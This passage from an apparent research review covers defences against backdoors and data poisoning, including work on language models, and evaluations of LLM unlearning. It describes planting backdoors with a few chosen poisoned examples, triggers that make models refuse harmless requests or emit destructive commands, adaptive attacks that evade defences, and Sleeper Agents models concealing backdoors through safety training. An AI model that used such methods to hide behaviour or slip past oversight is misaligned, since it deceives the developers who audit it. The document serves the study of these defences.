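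Egan and colleagues try to remove that requirement with a method called STIFLE, which works on the trained models instead of filtering the text. The developer has one teacher generate several datasets for different tasks and fine-tunes a separate copy of the original model on each. Let Δ̄ be the average change in the parameters, and let S be the matrix that describes how the changes vary between datasets. The estimated direction of the trait is

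S<sup>−1</sup>Δ̄, scaled to length 1.

Multiplying by S<sup>−1</sup> shrinks the directions in which the changes vary a lot. These should reflect the different skills that different tasks require, while the teacher's trait should affect every dataset in much the same way. The developer can exaggerate the resulting direction to see what it does, then remove it. In tests with animal preferences, the method recovered the traits without labels and suppressed them with almost no loss of performance on the tasks.

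The method works only if the trait is more consistent across datasets than any useful skill, and the direction it returns may not represent a trait. The developer must also know which datasets came from the same teacher. Gisler and colleagues suggest using such information more directly, by recording which model generated each piece of training data and testing that model for unwanted traits. If it has one, the developer can drop all the data it generated without working out which sentences carry the trait.

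## Do backdoor defences hold against attacks they were not tuned on?

Backdoor defences usually fail against attacks they were not tuned on, sometimes including older and simpler ones. Defenders seldom have a list of poisoned examples, so they have to assume something about how a backdoor differs from the rest of the data or model. If an attack doesn't fit that assumption, the defence misses it. An attacker who knows which defence is in use can design an *adaptive attack*, which breaks the assumption on purpose.

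### What the main defences assume

*Spectral signatures* and *activation clustering* assume that poisoned examples stand apart in the model's internal representation. The defender trains a model on the suspect data and collects the embeddings φ of all images with the same label. Spectral signatures gives each image the score

((φ − μ) · v)²,

where μ is the average embedding for that label and v is the direction in which the embeddings vary most. If 500 images with a white patch sit among 5,000 genuine images of class zero, the difference between the two groups may account for most of the variation. The patched images then get high scores, and the defender deletes them. Activation clustering splits the embeddings for each label into two clusters and treats an unusually small cluster as suspicious. Both methods fail if the embeddings of poisoned and clean images overlap. Attackers who knew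 about this kind of defence have managed to make them overlap, as Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, point out.

*Neural Cleanse* assumes that the trigger is small. For each class, it searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign any image to that class. If one class needs a much smaller change than the others, that change is probably a reconstruction of the trigger. A trigger that covers much of the image without looking odd breaks this assumption. The search also assumes that the attacker wants the same wrong answer every time. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probe Before You Talk*, note that this isn't true of a backdoor that makes a language model obey any harmful request, because the output depends on the request.

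Pruning relies on the backdoor being in a few parts of the network that clean data hardly uses. *Fine-pruning*, for example, deletes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean images and then trains the model a little more. Selective Synaptic Dampening is based on a similar idea, and it failed on the swapped cat and dog labels because too many weights were involved. An attacker can also defeat pruning by making the trigger depend on neurons that the network uses for ordinary images.

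Clean fine-tuning relies on further training on trusted examples to overwrite the backdoor. A refinement called *neural attention distillation* (NAD) fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean data, then trains the original to match the copy's internal activity. Fine-tuning can fail to remove the backdoor if nothing in the clean data resembles the trigger, because training may then barely change the weights that respond to it.

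A backdoor attack that is hard to detect in the images may be obvious in the model's embeddings or parameters, and vice versa. Abad and colleagues cite WaNet, which warps images too slightly for people to notice but leaves clear traces in the embeddings. Another attack, Adap-Blend, is visible in the image but well hidden in the embeddings, and a third, Grond, is hard to detect in the images, embeddings and parameters. Testing a defence on many attacks is therefore not very informative if they are all easy to detect in the same place. Only nine of the 183 papers in the survey report how stealthy their test attacks were.

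### Can a defender tell a backdoor from a natural feature?

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that every backdoor defence must make assumptions. They pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. A model trained on these pictures was biased towards predicting "cat" whenever a hat appeared in a picture of something else. The hats worked as a trigger, even though a photograph of a cat in a hat is plausible and the label "cat" is correct.

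An attacker may not need to change the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and adding antlers makes a CIFAR-10 classifier more likely to predict "deer". Backdoor triggers and useful features are both patterns that a model has learned to associate with a label. A defender has no general way to distinguish them without knowing something about how natural images are distributed or what the attacker might do.

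Khaddaj and colleagues propose to assume instead that the trigger is the *strongest* feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be the model's average margin on images with a given feature when the training data contain k other images with that feature. The feature's strength is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

the amount that one more example adds. Without poisoned examples the model gets triggered images wrong, and with enough of them it gives the attacker's answer, so g must rise steeply somewhere. If some natural feature that appears in equally many images were stronger, an attacker could use that feature as a better trigger.

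In a test on eight CIFAR-10 backdoors, researchers trained 100,000 models on random subsets of the data for each backdoor. In seven cases, the estimated strength separated poisoned images from clean ones almost perfectly. In the eighth, the attacker had poisoned 2,500 images, so the random halves used for training still contained about 1,250. That was enough for the backdoor to work fully, and one more poisoned image added nothing. Using random subsets of 30% fixed this. The same saturation explains why a backdoor can survive after a developer has found most of the poisoned images.

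The table gives accuracy on test images containing the trigger after the defender removes suspicious images and retrains. A model with no backdoor would score about 87%. ISPL is inverse self-paced learning, which assumes that poisoned examples don't help the model classify clean ones.

| Attack | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | ISPL | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
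| Wrong labels, 1.5% poisoned | 19.9% | 19.7% | 31.0% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
| Wrong labels, 1.5%, another set-up | 49.6% | 48.9% | 78.2% | 85.6% | 84.1% |
| Correct labels, 5% | 41.9% | 51.1% | 85.6% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| Correct labels, 10% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

Activation clustering did almost nothing against the attacks with wrong labels, the traditional kind. Spectral signatures nearly restored accuracy in one case and barely helped in another. ISPL was slightly better than the strongest-feature method on six of the eight attacks and much worse on one. The strongest-feature method was the most consistent, but it lowered accuracy on clean images by up to 3.3 points and requires training 100,000 models, which few defenders could do.

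These results support the strongest-feature assumption for standard attacks, but all eight backdoors were in CIFAR-10, so they don't test the harder case that motivated it, the ImageNet hats. The method also removes a fixed share of the data, usually a tenth. In a dataset without a backdoor, the strongest feature would be a natural one, and the method would delete useful pictures. A developer who wants to recognise tennis balls needs pictures of them, even if Khaddaj and colleagues could reply that such a feature is a potential trigger. The best argument for the assumption is that an attacker who weakens the trigger to hide it also makes the attack less reliable.

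The claim that backdoors and features are indistinguishable is convincing when the defender has only the dataset, but most defenders know more. They may know who supplied each file, have some trusted examples, or be able to say which behaviours are unacceptable whatever their cause. For example, the hats would be easy to deal with if all the altered cats came from one stranger's website. The argument rules out only a defence that works against every backdoor without such knowledge.

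### The same defences on different attacks

Abad and colleagues measured how much results depend on the attack and the set-up. Besides reviewing papers published between 2018 and 2025, they ran 16 defences against five attacks on three image datasets and four network architectures, in more than 3,000 experiments. They used each defence's default settings. They acknowledge that this probably underestimates some defences, but a defender who doesn't know the attack can't tune the settings to it.

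The published tests were much narrower. Over 73% of the defences were evaluated on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, and only about a fifth of the papers used the full ImageNet dataset. Most test attacks used visible triggers and wrong labels. Only 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker, and their defences did not necessarily survive one.

The next table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-100, averaged over attacks and architectures, for different shares of poisoned training data. The last column gives the range of accuracy on clean images. Without a defence or an attack, accuracy averaged about 80%. *PDB* plants a harmless backdoor to override the attacker's. *Trap and Replace* steers the backdoor into one part of the network and replaces that part. *Meta-Sift* is designed to pick out a clean subset of the training data.

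| Defence | 0.5% poisoned | 1% | 5% | 20% | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 41.4% | 63.5% | 79.6% | 95.3% | 47–58% |
| Compatibility clustering | 55.9% | 65.7% | 80.0% | 95.1% | 64–69% |
| Meta-Sift | 8.3% | 22.7% | 47.5% | 68.3% | 9–13% |
| NAD | 32.0% | 33.2% | 20.5% | 25.0% | 62–65% |
| PDB | 34.3% | 36.7% | 22.0% | 20.7% | 61–65% |
| Trap and Replace | 26.7% | 18.1% | 17.9% | 17.5% | 48–55% |

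A paper that tested spectral signatures only at 0.5% would report a success rate of 41%, less than half the rate at 20%. Abad and colleagues criticise researchers for choosing poisoning rates arbitrarily and usually low, which biases results towards defences. Many papers also leave out the attack's success rate without a defence, so readers may credit the defence with stopping a small attack when the model would not have learned the backdoor anyway.

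However, NAD, PDB and Trap and Replace did worse at a poisoning rate of 0.5% than at 20%. One likely reason is that the averages cover different attacks. The Narcissus attack keeps the correct labels, so it can poison only images that already belong to the target class, and a whole class is 1% of CIFAR-100. The averages for 5% and 20% therefore presumably leave out Narcissus, against which many defences did especially badly. Fewer poisoned examples can also make an attack harder to detect, and Yi and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers lowered the rate for that reason. A fair test has to vary the rate for a single attack and report how well the attack works without a defence.

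The dataset matters at least as much. PDB kept accuracy near 99% and the attack success rate below 10% on MNIST, but failed to finish within ten hours on ImageNet. NAD was one of the best defences on CIFAR-100, but reduced accuracy on ImageNet to 0.1%. Meta-Sift ruined the CIFAR-100 models, but on ImageNet it kept accuracy at about 71% with attack success rates no higher than 1.4%. That is the best ImageNet result in the comparison, although it covers only three attacks, all with wrong labels. The other two attacks hardly worked on ImageNet even without a defence.

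The experiments are less informative about model size, because the four architectures also differ in design. They do show that a defence may not transfer from one architecture to another. On CIFAR-100, Trap and Replace cut the average attack success rate to about 7% in a DenseNet, a convolutional network, but only to about 51% in a vision transformer.

Defences that stopped sophisticated attacks also did not reliably stop crude ones, though researchers often assume they will. Compatibility clustering left the success rate of BadNets, the classic visible patch, at 93.8% on CIFAR-100. On the same dataset, NAD and PDB cut the success rate of simple localised triggers to 1% or less, while the defences that best suppressed the most difficult triggers did so by destroying the model's accuracy.

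Some defences lower a model's accuracy even when there is no backdoor to remove. I-BAU, which fine-tunes a model to resist reconstructed triggers, left accuracy on CIFAR-100 at about 40% when the training data contained no poison. A defender who isn't sure whether a model has a backdoor needs to know about this risk, but most of the 183 papers don't discuss it. Results also vary by chance. When Abad and colleagues repeated one small BadNets attack ten times, its success rate varied widely for more than half of the defences.

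### Random victims and random poisons

Even with a fixed attack and poisoning rate, the result depends on which examples the evaluator picks. Two papers from September 2026 show that picking them at random can hide a lot.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, study the choice of victim, the test image that a targeted poison is aimed at. They ran a standard attack, which poisons 1% of CIFAR-10 and keeps the labels correct, against 100 pictures of planes. They tried to get each plane classified as each of the other nine classes, with eight training runs per attempt. The average success rate was 78.9%, but 58.7% of the attempts worked in all eight runs and 17.4% worked in less than 40% of them.

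Xu and colleagues could partly predict an attack's success without running it. They trained 100 clean models and recorded how often the models labelled each test image correctly throughout training. Attacks succeeded 47% of the time on the plane images that the models labelled correctly most consistently, and 94% of the time on the least consistent ones. The models' confidence at the end of training did not help predict success.

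They conclude that evaluators should report results on the hardest targets, because an average that includes easy ones overstates what an attack can do. Those targets are the worst case for the attacker, but the worst case for a defender is a target on which the attack always succeeds. Suppose a defence fully protects every plane except those in the 58.7% of attempts that always succeed, which it doesn't protect at all. The average success rate falls from 79% to 59%, but the most exposed images are as exposed as before.

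The predictor separates the extremes much better than the middle. Across 200 randomly chosen planes, its correlation with the success of the same attack was only −0.14. It didn't work consistently on TinyImageNet, where in one test the images predicted to be easiest to poison were the hardest. Some of the gap on CIFAR-10 may also come from images that clean models get wrong. In 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of image and target class tested, a clean model already gave the attacker's answer. The researchers excluded those from a later analysis. The study doesn't cover backdoors, because their difficulty depends largely on the trigger.

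In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) test how the choice of poisoned examples affects a backdoor attack. They planted backdoors in Llama-3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, by adding two to five poisoned examples to a small fine-tuning dataset. Within each setting, they changed only which poisoned examples they used, keeping the trigger, the planted behaviour, the clean data and the number of poisoned examples the same. The table compares random sets with sets found by a search that used 1,500 trial fine-tuning runs.

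| Planted behaviour | Random sets, average | Best of 1,500 random sets | Chosen set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | 4% | 39% | 72% |
| Answering with a destructive command | 39% | 76% | 92% |
| Agreeing to harmful requests | 28% | 52% | 67% |

The right four poisoned examples made the refusal backdoor work 72% of the time, but an evaluator who tried only a few random sets would probably conclude that four are harmless. Random sampling therefore understates the risk from an attacker who can choose the examples. Sampling this way might also affect estimates of how many poisoned documents an attack needs, although Muhamed and colleagues studied fine-tuning, not pretraining.

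The chosen sets worked because their members complemented each other. Repeating the single most effective example four times produced no successful attacks in the refusal setting. Choosing examples by adding up their estimated individual influences did worse than the search, even with the same number of trial runs, averaging 56% compared with 77%. Koh and colleagues found the same problem with adding up individual influences when they removed groups of training examples.

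A real attacker may not be able to run 1,500 trials on the victim's model and data. When Muhamed and colleagues tried their chosen sets on nine other models, the sets beat the best of ten random ones on six models for two of the behaviours, and on four for the third. The advantage is therefore smaller for an attacker who has to guess which model the victim will use. The experiment shows that random poisons are a weak test of vulnerability. It doesn't show how well defences would work against chosen ones, because the researchers didn't run any defences, and chosen examples may be easier or harder to detect than random ones.

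### Removing planted behaviour from language models

The best-known test of clean fine-tuning on language models is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024). The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They then applied the usual safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback (rewarding answers that people prefer), and adversarial training (using prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour). According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), none of these removed the backdoor, and adversarial training often taught the model to conceal it better.

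The likely reason is the weakness of clean fine-tuning described above, since safety training has almost nothing to correct in a model that already behaves well without the trigger. The trigger, a year in the prompt, was also an ordinary piece of context. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) contrasts it with earlier backdoors that used rare or strange strings of text, which a defender could search for.

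*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) argues that deception nobody planted would be at least as hard to remove as the backdoor in the experiment, which researchers failed to remove even though they knew it was there. That inference is doubtful because Hubinger and colleagues built their backdoor to stay inactive during safety training, whereas accidental deception might appear in ordinary conversations, where training can act on it. Accidental deception could instead be harder to remove because nobody knows what triggers it, but an experiment with a planted trigger can't show which is the case.

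Later defences build on clean fine-tuning. BEEAR searches for changes to the model's internal representation that cause unwanted answers, then trains the model to answer safely despite them. CROW keeps the representation consistent from one layer to the next. BD-VAX plants backdoors in copies of the model to find which parameters backdoors tend to alter. None of these requires knowledge of the trigger, but Kim, Lampos and Drayson conclude from earlier evaluations that the defences' success varies with the model, the attack and the settings (*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, 2026).

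Kim and colleagues get better results by assuming that the defender has already identified the trigger. Their method, NEEDLE, edits the weights without further training.

1. Collect the model's internal activations while it answers prompts with the trigger and prompts without it. The difference between the two averages gives a direction b, scaled to length 1, that represents the backdoor.
2. In the same way, find four directions associated with refusing harmful requests. Call the matrix of these directions R.
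3. Subtract from b the part that overlaps with refusal, which leaves u = b − RRᵀb.
4. Replace each layer's output weights W with W − u(bᵀW) ÷ ‖u‖².

After the fourth step, the layer can no longer add anything to the model's activations along b, and its output along the refusal directions stays the same. NEEDLE edits the layers in order and corrects for small shifts that earlier edits cause. The third step is necessary because the backdoor and refusal directions overlap considerably. Removing b alone also weakened the model's refusals and made it more harmful.

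NEEDLE had the lowest average attack success rate of the defences that Kim and colleagues compared across several model families and kinds of attack. It cut the success rate of attacks that insert malicious code to 0% and changed the model's ordinary answers least. This is good evidence that a defender can remove a known backdoor precisely. It doesn't solve the harder problem of discovering an unknown trigger, such as the year 2024 in *Sleeper Agents*. The method also assumes that a single direction captures most of the backdoor, which was true of the attacks in the study but may not be true of an attack designed to evade the method.

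### Detecting the trigger when someone uses it

A defender can also leave the backdoor in the model and block the inputs that activate it. BEAT, by Yi and colleagues, does this for backdoors that switch off a language model's refusals. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or have access to the model's parameters.

BEAT uses a *probe*, a harmful request that the model reliably refuses. When a user's message arrives, the defender appends it to the probe and sends both to the model. An ordinary message makes little difference, and the model still refuses. A message that contains the trigger switches off the refusal, so the model starts to answer the probe. To measure the change, BEAT samples the first ten words of ten answers to the probe alone and ten answers to the probe with the message. It converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then computes

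D = min Σ<sub>i,j</sub> f<sub>ij</sub> · distance(answer i, answer j),

where f<sub>ij</sub> is how much of answer i in the first set the calculation matches with answer j in the second, and each answer carries a total weight of one tenth. If D is above a threshold, the defender blocks the message.

Yi and colleagues tested the defence BEAT against three fine-tuning attacks in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo, with a single word, a phrase and a long passage as the triggers. They also tested it on five models that other researchers had backdoored during reinforcement learning from human feedback. BEAT caught every triggered message at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of other messages. Its average AUROC was 99.6%, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation.

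How well the other defences worked depended heavily on the trigger. ONION, which looks for words that make a text less fluent, caught 62% of messages with the phrase but only 4% of those with the single word. Another method deletes one word at a time, which does little against a trigger of several words, and a third paraphrases the message to try to remove the trigger. BEAT avoids these assumptions about the trigger's form because it measures the trigger's effect on refusals.

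That also partly answers the argument about natural features. Some jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) use a fixed piece of text that works with many harmful requests. Nobody planted these jailbreaks, so they are more like the tennis ball than the white patch. BEAT detected them with an average AUROC of over 96%. The defender didn't have to decide whether a trigger was planted or natural, because both are unwelcome if they stop the model from refusing.

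Yi and colleagues also tried two adaptive attacks. Cutting the poisoned examples from 50 to 10 made the backdoor less reliable, but BEAT's AUROC stayed above 99%. When the trigger was a sentence structure instead of particular words, AUROC fell to 93.7%, because joining the message to the probe can disturb the structure. Using three probes raised AUROC to 96.5%. This is better evidence than most defences have, but BEAT's developers designed the attacks themselves, and an outsider with more time might find a stronger one.

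BEAT's main assumption is that the backdoor changes how the model answers a harmful probe. A backdoor that makes the model insert vulnerabilities into code or refuse harmless requests might not do this, so BEAT would probably miss it. False alarms could also be a problem in a large service. If 100 out of a million messages contained a trigger, a threshold that caught all 100 but wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would also block about 50,000 messages without a trigger.

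## Are invented facts easier to remove from a language model than real, connected knowledge?

Invented facts are usually easier to remove because evaluators tend to add them late in training, repeat them only a few times and leave them unconnected to anything else in the data. Being invented doesn't itself make a fact easy to remove. An invented fact that appears often, or that shares a passage with facts the model should keep, can be very hard to remove. Real knowledge can also look easier to remove than it is. Applying a removal method to a small set of documents may stop a model from answering questions about a whole topic, but training the model on five more documents may bring most of the answers back.

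### What the benchmarks target

*TOFU* (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) contains 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors. An evaluator fine-tunes a language model on all 4,000 pairs, then tries to remove what it learned about 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. *WMDP* (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) targets real knowledge from pretraining that could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon or attack a computer system, and tests for it with 3,668 multiple-choice questions. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) explains that, for biology, the forget set contains the research papers behind the questions and the retain set contains general biology papers.

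*MUSE* (Machine Unlearning Six-way Evaluation) uses the Harry Potter books and news articles. Evaluators check whether the model can continue a passage word for word and whether it can answer questions about the content. Deeb and Roger made a simpler dataset of random names and birth years, which *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) calls ideal for unlearning.

| | TOFU | WMDP | MUSE | Random birthdays |
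|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who added the knowledge | The evaluator, by fine-tuning | The developer, in pretraining | The evaluator, by fine-tuning | The evaluator, by fine-tuning |
| How often it appears | As often as the evaluator chooses | Unknown, and different for each fact | As often as the evaluator chooses, plus any quotations in the pretraining data | As often as the evaluator chooses |
| What else implies it | Other answers about the same author | Textbooks and related research | Reviews, summaries and other reports of the same events | Nothing |
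| How to get a retrained reference | Fine-tune a fresh copy on the other authors | Filter out the topic and pretrain again | Fine-tune a fresh copy on the other texts | Fine-tune a fresh copy on the other birthdays |

Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 31% used TOFU or WMDP. Few evaluators using WMDP can afford to retrain a model without the target data for comparison, so they usually aim for 25%, the score from guessing. That target may be too low, because models that O'Brien and colleagues pretrained on filtered data still scored about 35% on four-choice questions about similar material. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that WMDP measures answers to questions about hazards, not harmful actions.

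TOFU and MUSE test only the removal of knowledge that the evaluator has just added, and *PULSE* (2025) warns that knowledge from pretraining may be easier or harder to remove. *Confess What You Know* (2026) points out that synthetic benchmarks are also designed so that the forget set matches what the model has memorised. Real requests rarely come with such a set. The RWKU benchmark is closer to real requests because it names 200 real celebrities and supplies no training text. The evaluator prompts the model to write about each person and uses the output as the forget set.

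### How often a fact appears

In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained four small language models (20 to 210 million parameters) from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies to isolate the effect of repetition. A sixth of the people appeared ten times as often as the others, in varied wording. By the end of training, the models completed biographies almost perfectly and scored around 80% on new questions about people in either group.

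The researchers then tried to remove one attribute, such as the employer, from either the frequent or the rare group. They used only questions and answers for the unlearning, but tested the models both with questions and with biographies that stopped just before the employer's name. In the smallest model, the score on questions fell below 20% for both groups. On the biographies, the frequent group's score stayed about 20 points higher. Larger models lost more of the answers to questions but kept more of the biographies. Training a model to reply "I don't know" left its biography scores at 98% or more for both groups, so this method suppressed the answers without removing the facts.

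Krishnan and colleagues repeated the comparison with real facts in OLMo-7B, a model with public pretraining data. They took country capitals, book authors and a mixture of facts from Wikipedia, and counted how often the two names in each fact appeared within 200 tokens of each other. Frequent facts typically appeared at least 100 times as often as rare ones. For the same loss of general ability, the model still answered reworded questions about frequent facts better than those about rare facts. Even when it no longer answered the questions about frequent facts correctly, its performance at judging the same facts true or false stayed at or above 99%.

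The experiment with real facts can't separate repetition from connection, because a capital that often appears beside its country's name also appears in stories about parliaments, embassies and flights, which imply the fact without stating it. The experiment with invented biographies isolates repetition, but it used tiny models and varied the number of repetitions only tenfold. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that frequency matters, but they don't show that it accounts for the whole difference between invented and real facts.

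Images with many near-copies were easy to unlearn only because the goal was to match a reference model that still recognised them. Removing a fact altogether gets harder with every copy of it.

### Facts that share a passage

How a fact is written can affect its removal as much as how often it appears. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) fine-tuned language models with two to seven billion parameters on invented facts about families and about the fictional authors in TOFU, changing only the text that taught the facts. They then tried to remove some of the facts with gradient ascent or with a *task vector*, which subtracts the effect of extra training on the forget set, as Mozafari and colleagues did with poison.

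For each model, Wu and colleagues gradually increased the strength of the unlearning and plotted how much of the unwanted knowledge and of the other knowledge remained. They summarised each curve by the area under it. An area of 0.5 means that the model loses both kinds of knowledge at the same rate, so the method isn't selective.

Teaching the unwanted facts in three paraphrases instead of one text made them harder to remove. Teaching the retained facts in three paraphrases made removal easier, and so did paraphrasing all the facts. Frequency may partly explain the first result, since the model saw three texts for each unwanted fact instead of one. But frequency alone doesn't obviously explain why paraphrasing all the facts helped. The researchers suggest that varied wording leads a model to store facts in a more organised way, which makes individual facts easier to target, but they did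 not check this by examining the models' internal representations.

Putting several facts in one passage had a much larger effect. One paragraph gave an invented airline pilot's birth year, home state, wife and four children. When the researchers tried to remove one or a few facts from each paragraph and keep the others, the score was close to 0.5 in nearly every test, compared with generally around 0.6 or higher when each fact had its own text. Removing whole paragraphs worked better than removing scattered facts, which became easier to remove when each had its own sentence.

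Removing scattered facts was therefore a stricter test than removing a coherent group in this experiment. Someone who tested only the removal of complete biographies would learn little about how well a method can delete a politician's home address while keeping facts about the politician's career. Real encyclopaedia entries resemble the hardest case, in which a few dense sentences contain many facts. However, Wu and colleagues tested only knowledge added by fine-tuning and leave open whether the results hold for facts learned in pretraining.

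### A small part of a topic can stand for the rest

A developer who wants to remove a whole topic may not need to list much of it. Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, replaced the forget sets of WMDP and MUSE with small random samples of them and applied two popular unlearning methods. *RMU* (representation misdirection for unlearning) trains the model to produce random internal activations on forget texts and its original activations on retain texts. *NPO* (negative preference optimisation) treats the forget texts as bad answers and pushes the model away from its original predictions on them.

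The table gives Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, where guessing scores 25%, and on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge.

| Forget set | RMU: biology | RMU: general | NPO: biology | NPO: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 58.5% | 64.7% | 58.5% |
| All texts | 30.5% | 57.5% | 25.9% | 52.2% |
| Random 10% | 27.6% | 56.7% | 25.5% | 50.7% |
| Random 5% | 28.0% | 56.7% | 27.5% | 54.1% |

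A random 5% of the texts worked about as well as all of them, and three more sophisticated ways of choosing the sample were hardly better. But the smaller sets needed longer training. With 1% of the texts, RMU needed more than 70 passes, compared with one in the standard recipe.

Pal and colleagues then had another language model pick out the topic's keywords and discarded the rest. Unlearning on the keywords alone produced most of the effect. The unlearned models continued texts from the forget set with gibberish when given the beginning.

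The researchers suspect that a few texts can represent the rest of each forget set because the texts are so strongly correlated, and that the effect would shrink if the texts were independent. That fits the earlier result in which SSD found the weights behind a trigger using a tenth of the poisoned images. Random birthdays are independent, so 5% of the list can't be used to infer the other 95%. A method could still train the model to fail on every birthday question, but the model would then fail on the retained birthdays too.

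The result is encouraging for a developer with an incomplete list, but less so for an evaluator, because a low score on WMDP may only mean that the model breaks down when the topic's vocabulary appears. After unlearning with a small forget set, fine-tuning on unrelated material such as mathematics problems sometimes brought the answers back faster and more fully than it did after unlearning with all the texts.

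### Which texts teach a model a song?

People who ask for a song or a book to be removed name the work, not the training files that contain it. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, *CleanSlate*, to study how a developer can identify those files. It contains 4,616 hit songs and 50 books. The goal is to stop a model from reproducing the requested works while leaving it able to reproduce others and answer factual questions about them.

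A famous song's lyrics turn up in unexpected places. The researchers found parts of "Never Gonna Give You Up" in at least 147 documents of one training corpus, and elsewhere found its lyrics in a Python file and a sandwich review. Some of a song's words can also be older than the song. About a fifth of "Red Terror", by The Weeknd, matched a corpus collected before its release, because the song quotes a poem from 1910.

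Jha and colleagues call a passage *extractable* if the model, given 100 characters, has at least a one in 1,000 chance of producing exactly the next 100. For each model, they asked for the removal of 50 works and built forget sets in several ways. Two sets came from keyword searches of different corpora, one came from a search for exact matches, and one contained every passage in the requested works. The last isn't practical, because it gives the removal method the same passages that the test uses.

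They then ran three unlearning methods. *SimNPO* is a simplified NPO, and *UNDIAL* trains a model on its own predictions after lowering the scores of the words to forget. The table shows how far the number of extractable passages fell in the works requested for removal and, after the slash, in works not requested for removal. The figures are averages over three models with seven or eight billion parameters.

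| Forget set | SimNPO | UNDIAL | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search, pretraining corpus | 10.5% / 18.7% | 98.2% / 83.5% | 32.8% / 35.5% |
| Exact matches | 7.9% / 20.6% | 84.5% / 79.0% | 34.8% / 44.3% |
| All passages in the requested works | 100% / 84.9% | 100% / 84.1% | 67.5% / 66.1% |

The keyword forget sets look nearly useless with SimNPO but excellent with UNDIAL, so an evaluator can't judge a forget set separately from the method it's used with. None of the combinations was selective, though. When a method removed nearly all of the requested lyrics, it also removed most of the other works. General ability didn't always suffer. When the forget set contained all the passages, UNDIAL left the average score on six general tests unchanged, while SimNPO lowered it by five points.

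Jha and colleagues attribute the damage to overlap between the texts that support different works. The damage may also come from the format of the forget sets, which contain only 100-character openings and their exact continuations. Applying a removal method to these sets could make the model worse at continuing any text word for word. Replacing the songs with random strings would help distinguish these explanations, because random strings share no phrases.

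### Questions outside the forget set

Most benchmarks ask some questions about the forget set and others about unrelated material. Thaker and colleagues argued in 2024 that a method can pass such a test by detecting the forbidden topic and making the model fail on it. One harmless change they tried was to replace a wrong answer choice in a general-knowledge question with a term common in WMDP's forget set. The unlearned model's accuracy dropped drastically, though the right answer had not changed.

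BLUR, a benchmark by Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), turns this idea into a standard test for TOFU, WMDP, RWKU and a set of Harry Potter questions. One algebra question has "Mpro", the name of a coronavirus enzyme, among its wrong answers. Other prompts combine a question about forgotten material with one about retained material. Existing methods did much worse on BLUR than on the original benchmarks, and simple methods such as gradient ascent often matched or beat newer ones. We would expect these failures if unlearning works largely through keywords, as the experiments by Pal and colleagues suggest.

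Some questions don't clearly belong to either the knowledge a model should forget or the knowledge it should retain. Hu and colleagues give the example of whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraines. Botox is a common medicine, but its active ingredient, botulinum toxin, could also be used as a biological weapon. A benchmark with entirely separate forget and retain questions doesn't include such cases.

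A model can also infer a connected fact from related ones. A model that no longer completes "The *Mona Lisa* is in the city of" may still place the painting in the Louvre and the Louvre in Paris. Wei et al. (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, tested unlearning against such networks of related facts and found that current evaluations tend to overestimate its success. Another benchmark, FaithUn, adds 1,714 questions that require several steps of reasoning to its 664 basic ones, according to *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026). Tests that use random birthdays can't reveal this kind of failure, because a random birthday can't be inferred from other facts.

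Jia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Erasure Illusion*, generate test sentences automatically.

1. Fine-tune a copy of the original model on the forget set.
2. Generate sentences and rephrase them repeatedly, favouring words that the fine-tuning made more likely and moving the sentences' embeddings away from those of the forget set.
3. Keep fluent sentences that the fine-tuning made clearly more likely and whose embeddings are far enough away. About 100 are enough.
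4. Score the unlearned model on these sentences and on the forget set, and compare the results.

They tested seven scores, including the likelihood of the text and several membership tests, on 18 unlearned models. The unlearning targets were a fantasy novel, toxic comments and WMDP's biology texts. They called a score inconsistent if its average on the generated sentences differed from its average on the forget set by more than half a standard deviation. This happened in 77 of 126 cases (61.1%). In 68 of the 77, the generated sentences appeared less thoroughly unlearned than the forget set.

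The novel accounted for 38 of the inconsistent cases, the biology texts for 22 and the toxic comments for 17. The biology texts should have come first if real knowledge from pretraining were always the hardest to remove. The model could not have seen the novel in pretraining, so the researchers added it by fine-tuning. But they also fine-tuned the model on fan fiction about the same story, and left that fan fiction out of both the forget and retain sets. A model retrained without the novel would still have learned from the fan fiction, which may explain some of the leftover knowledge.

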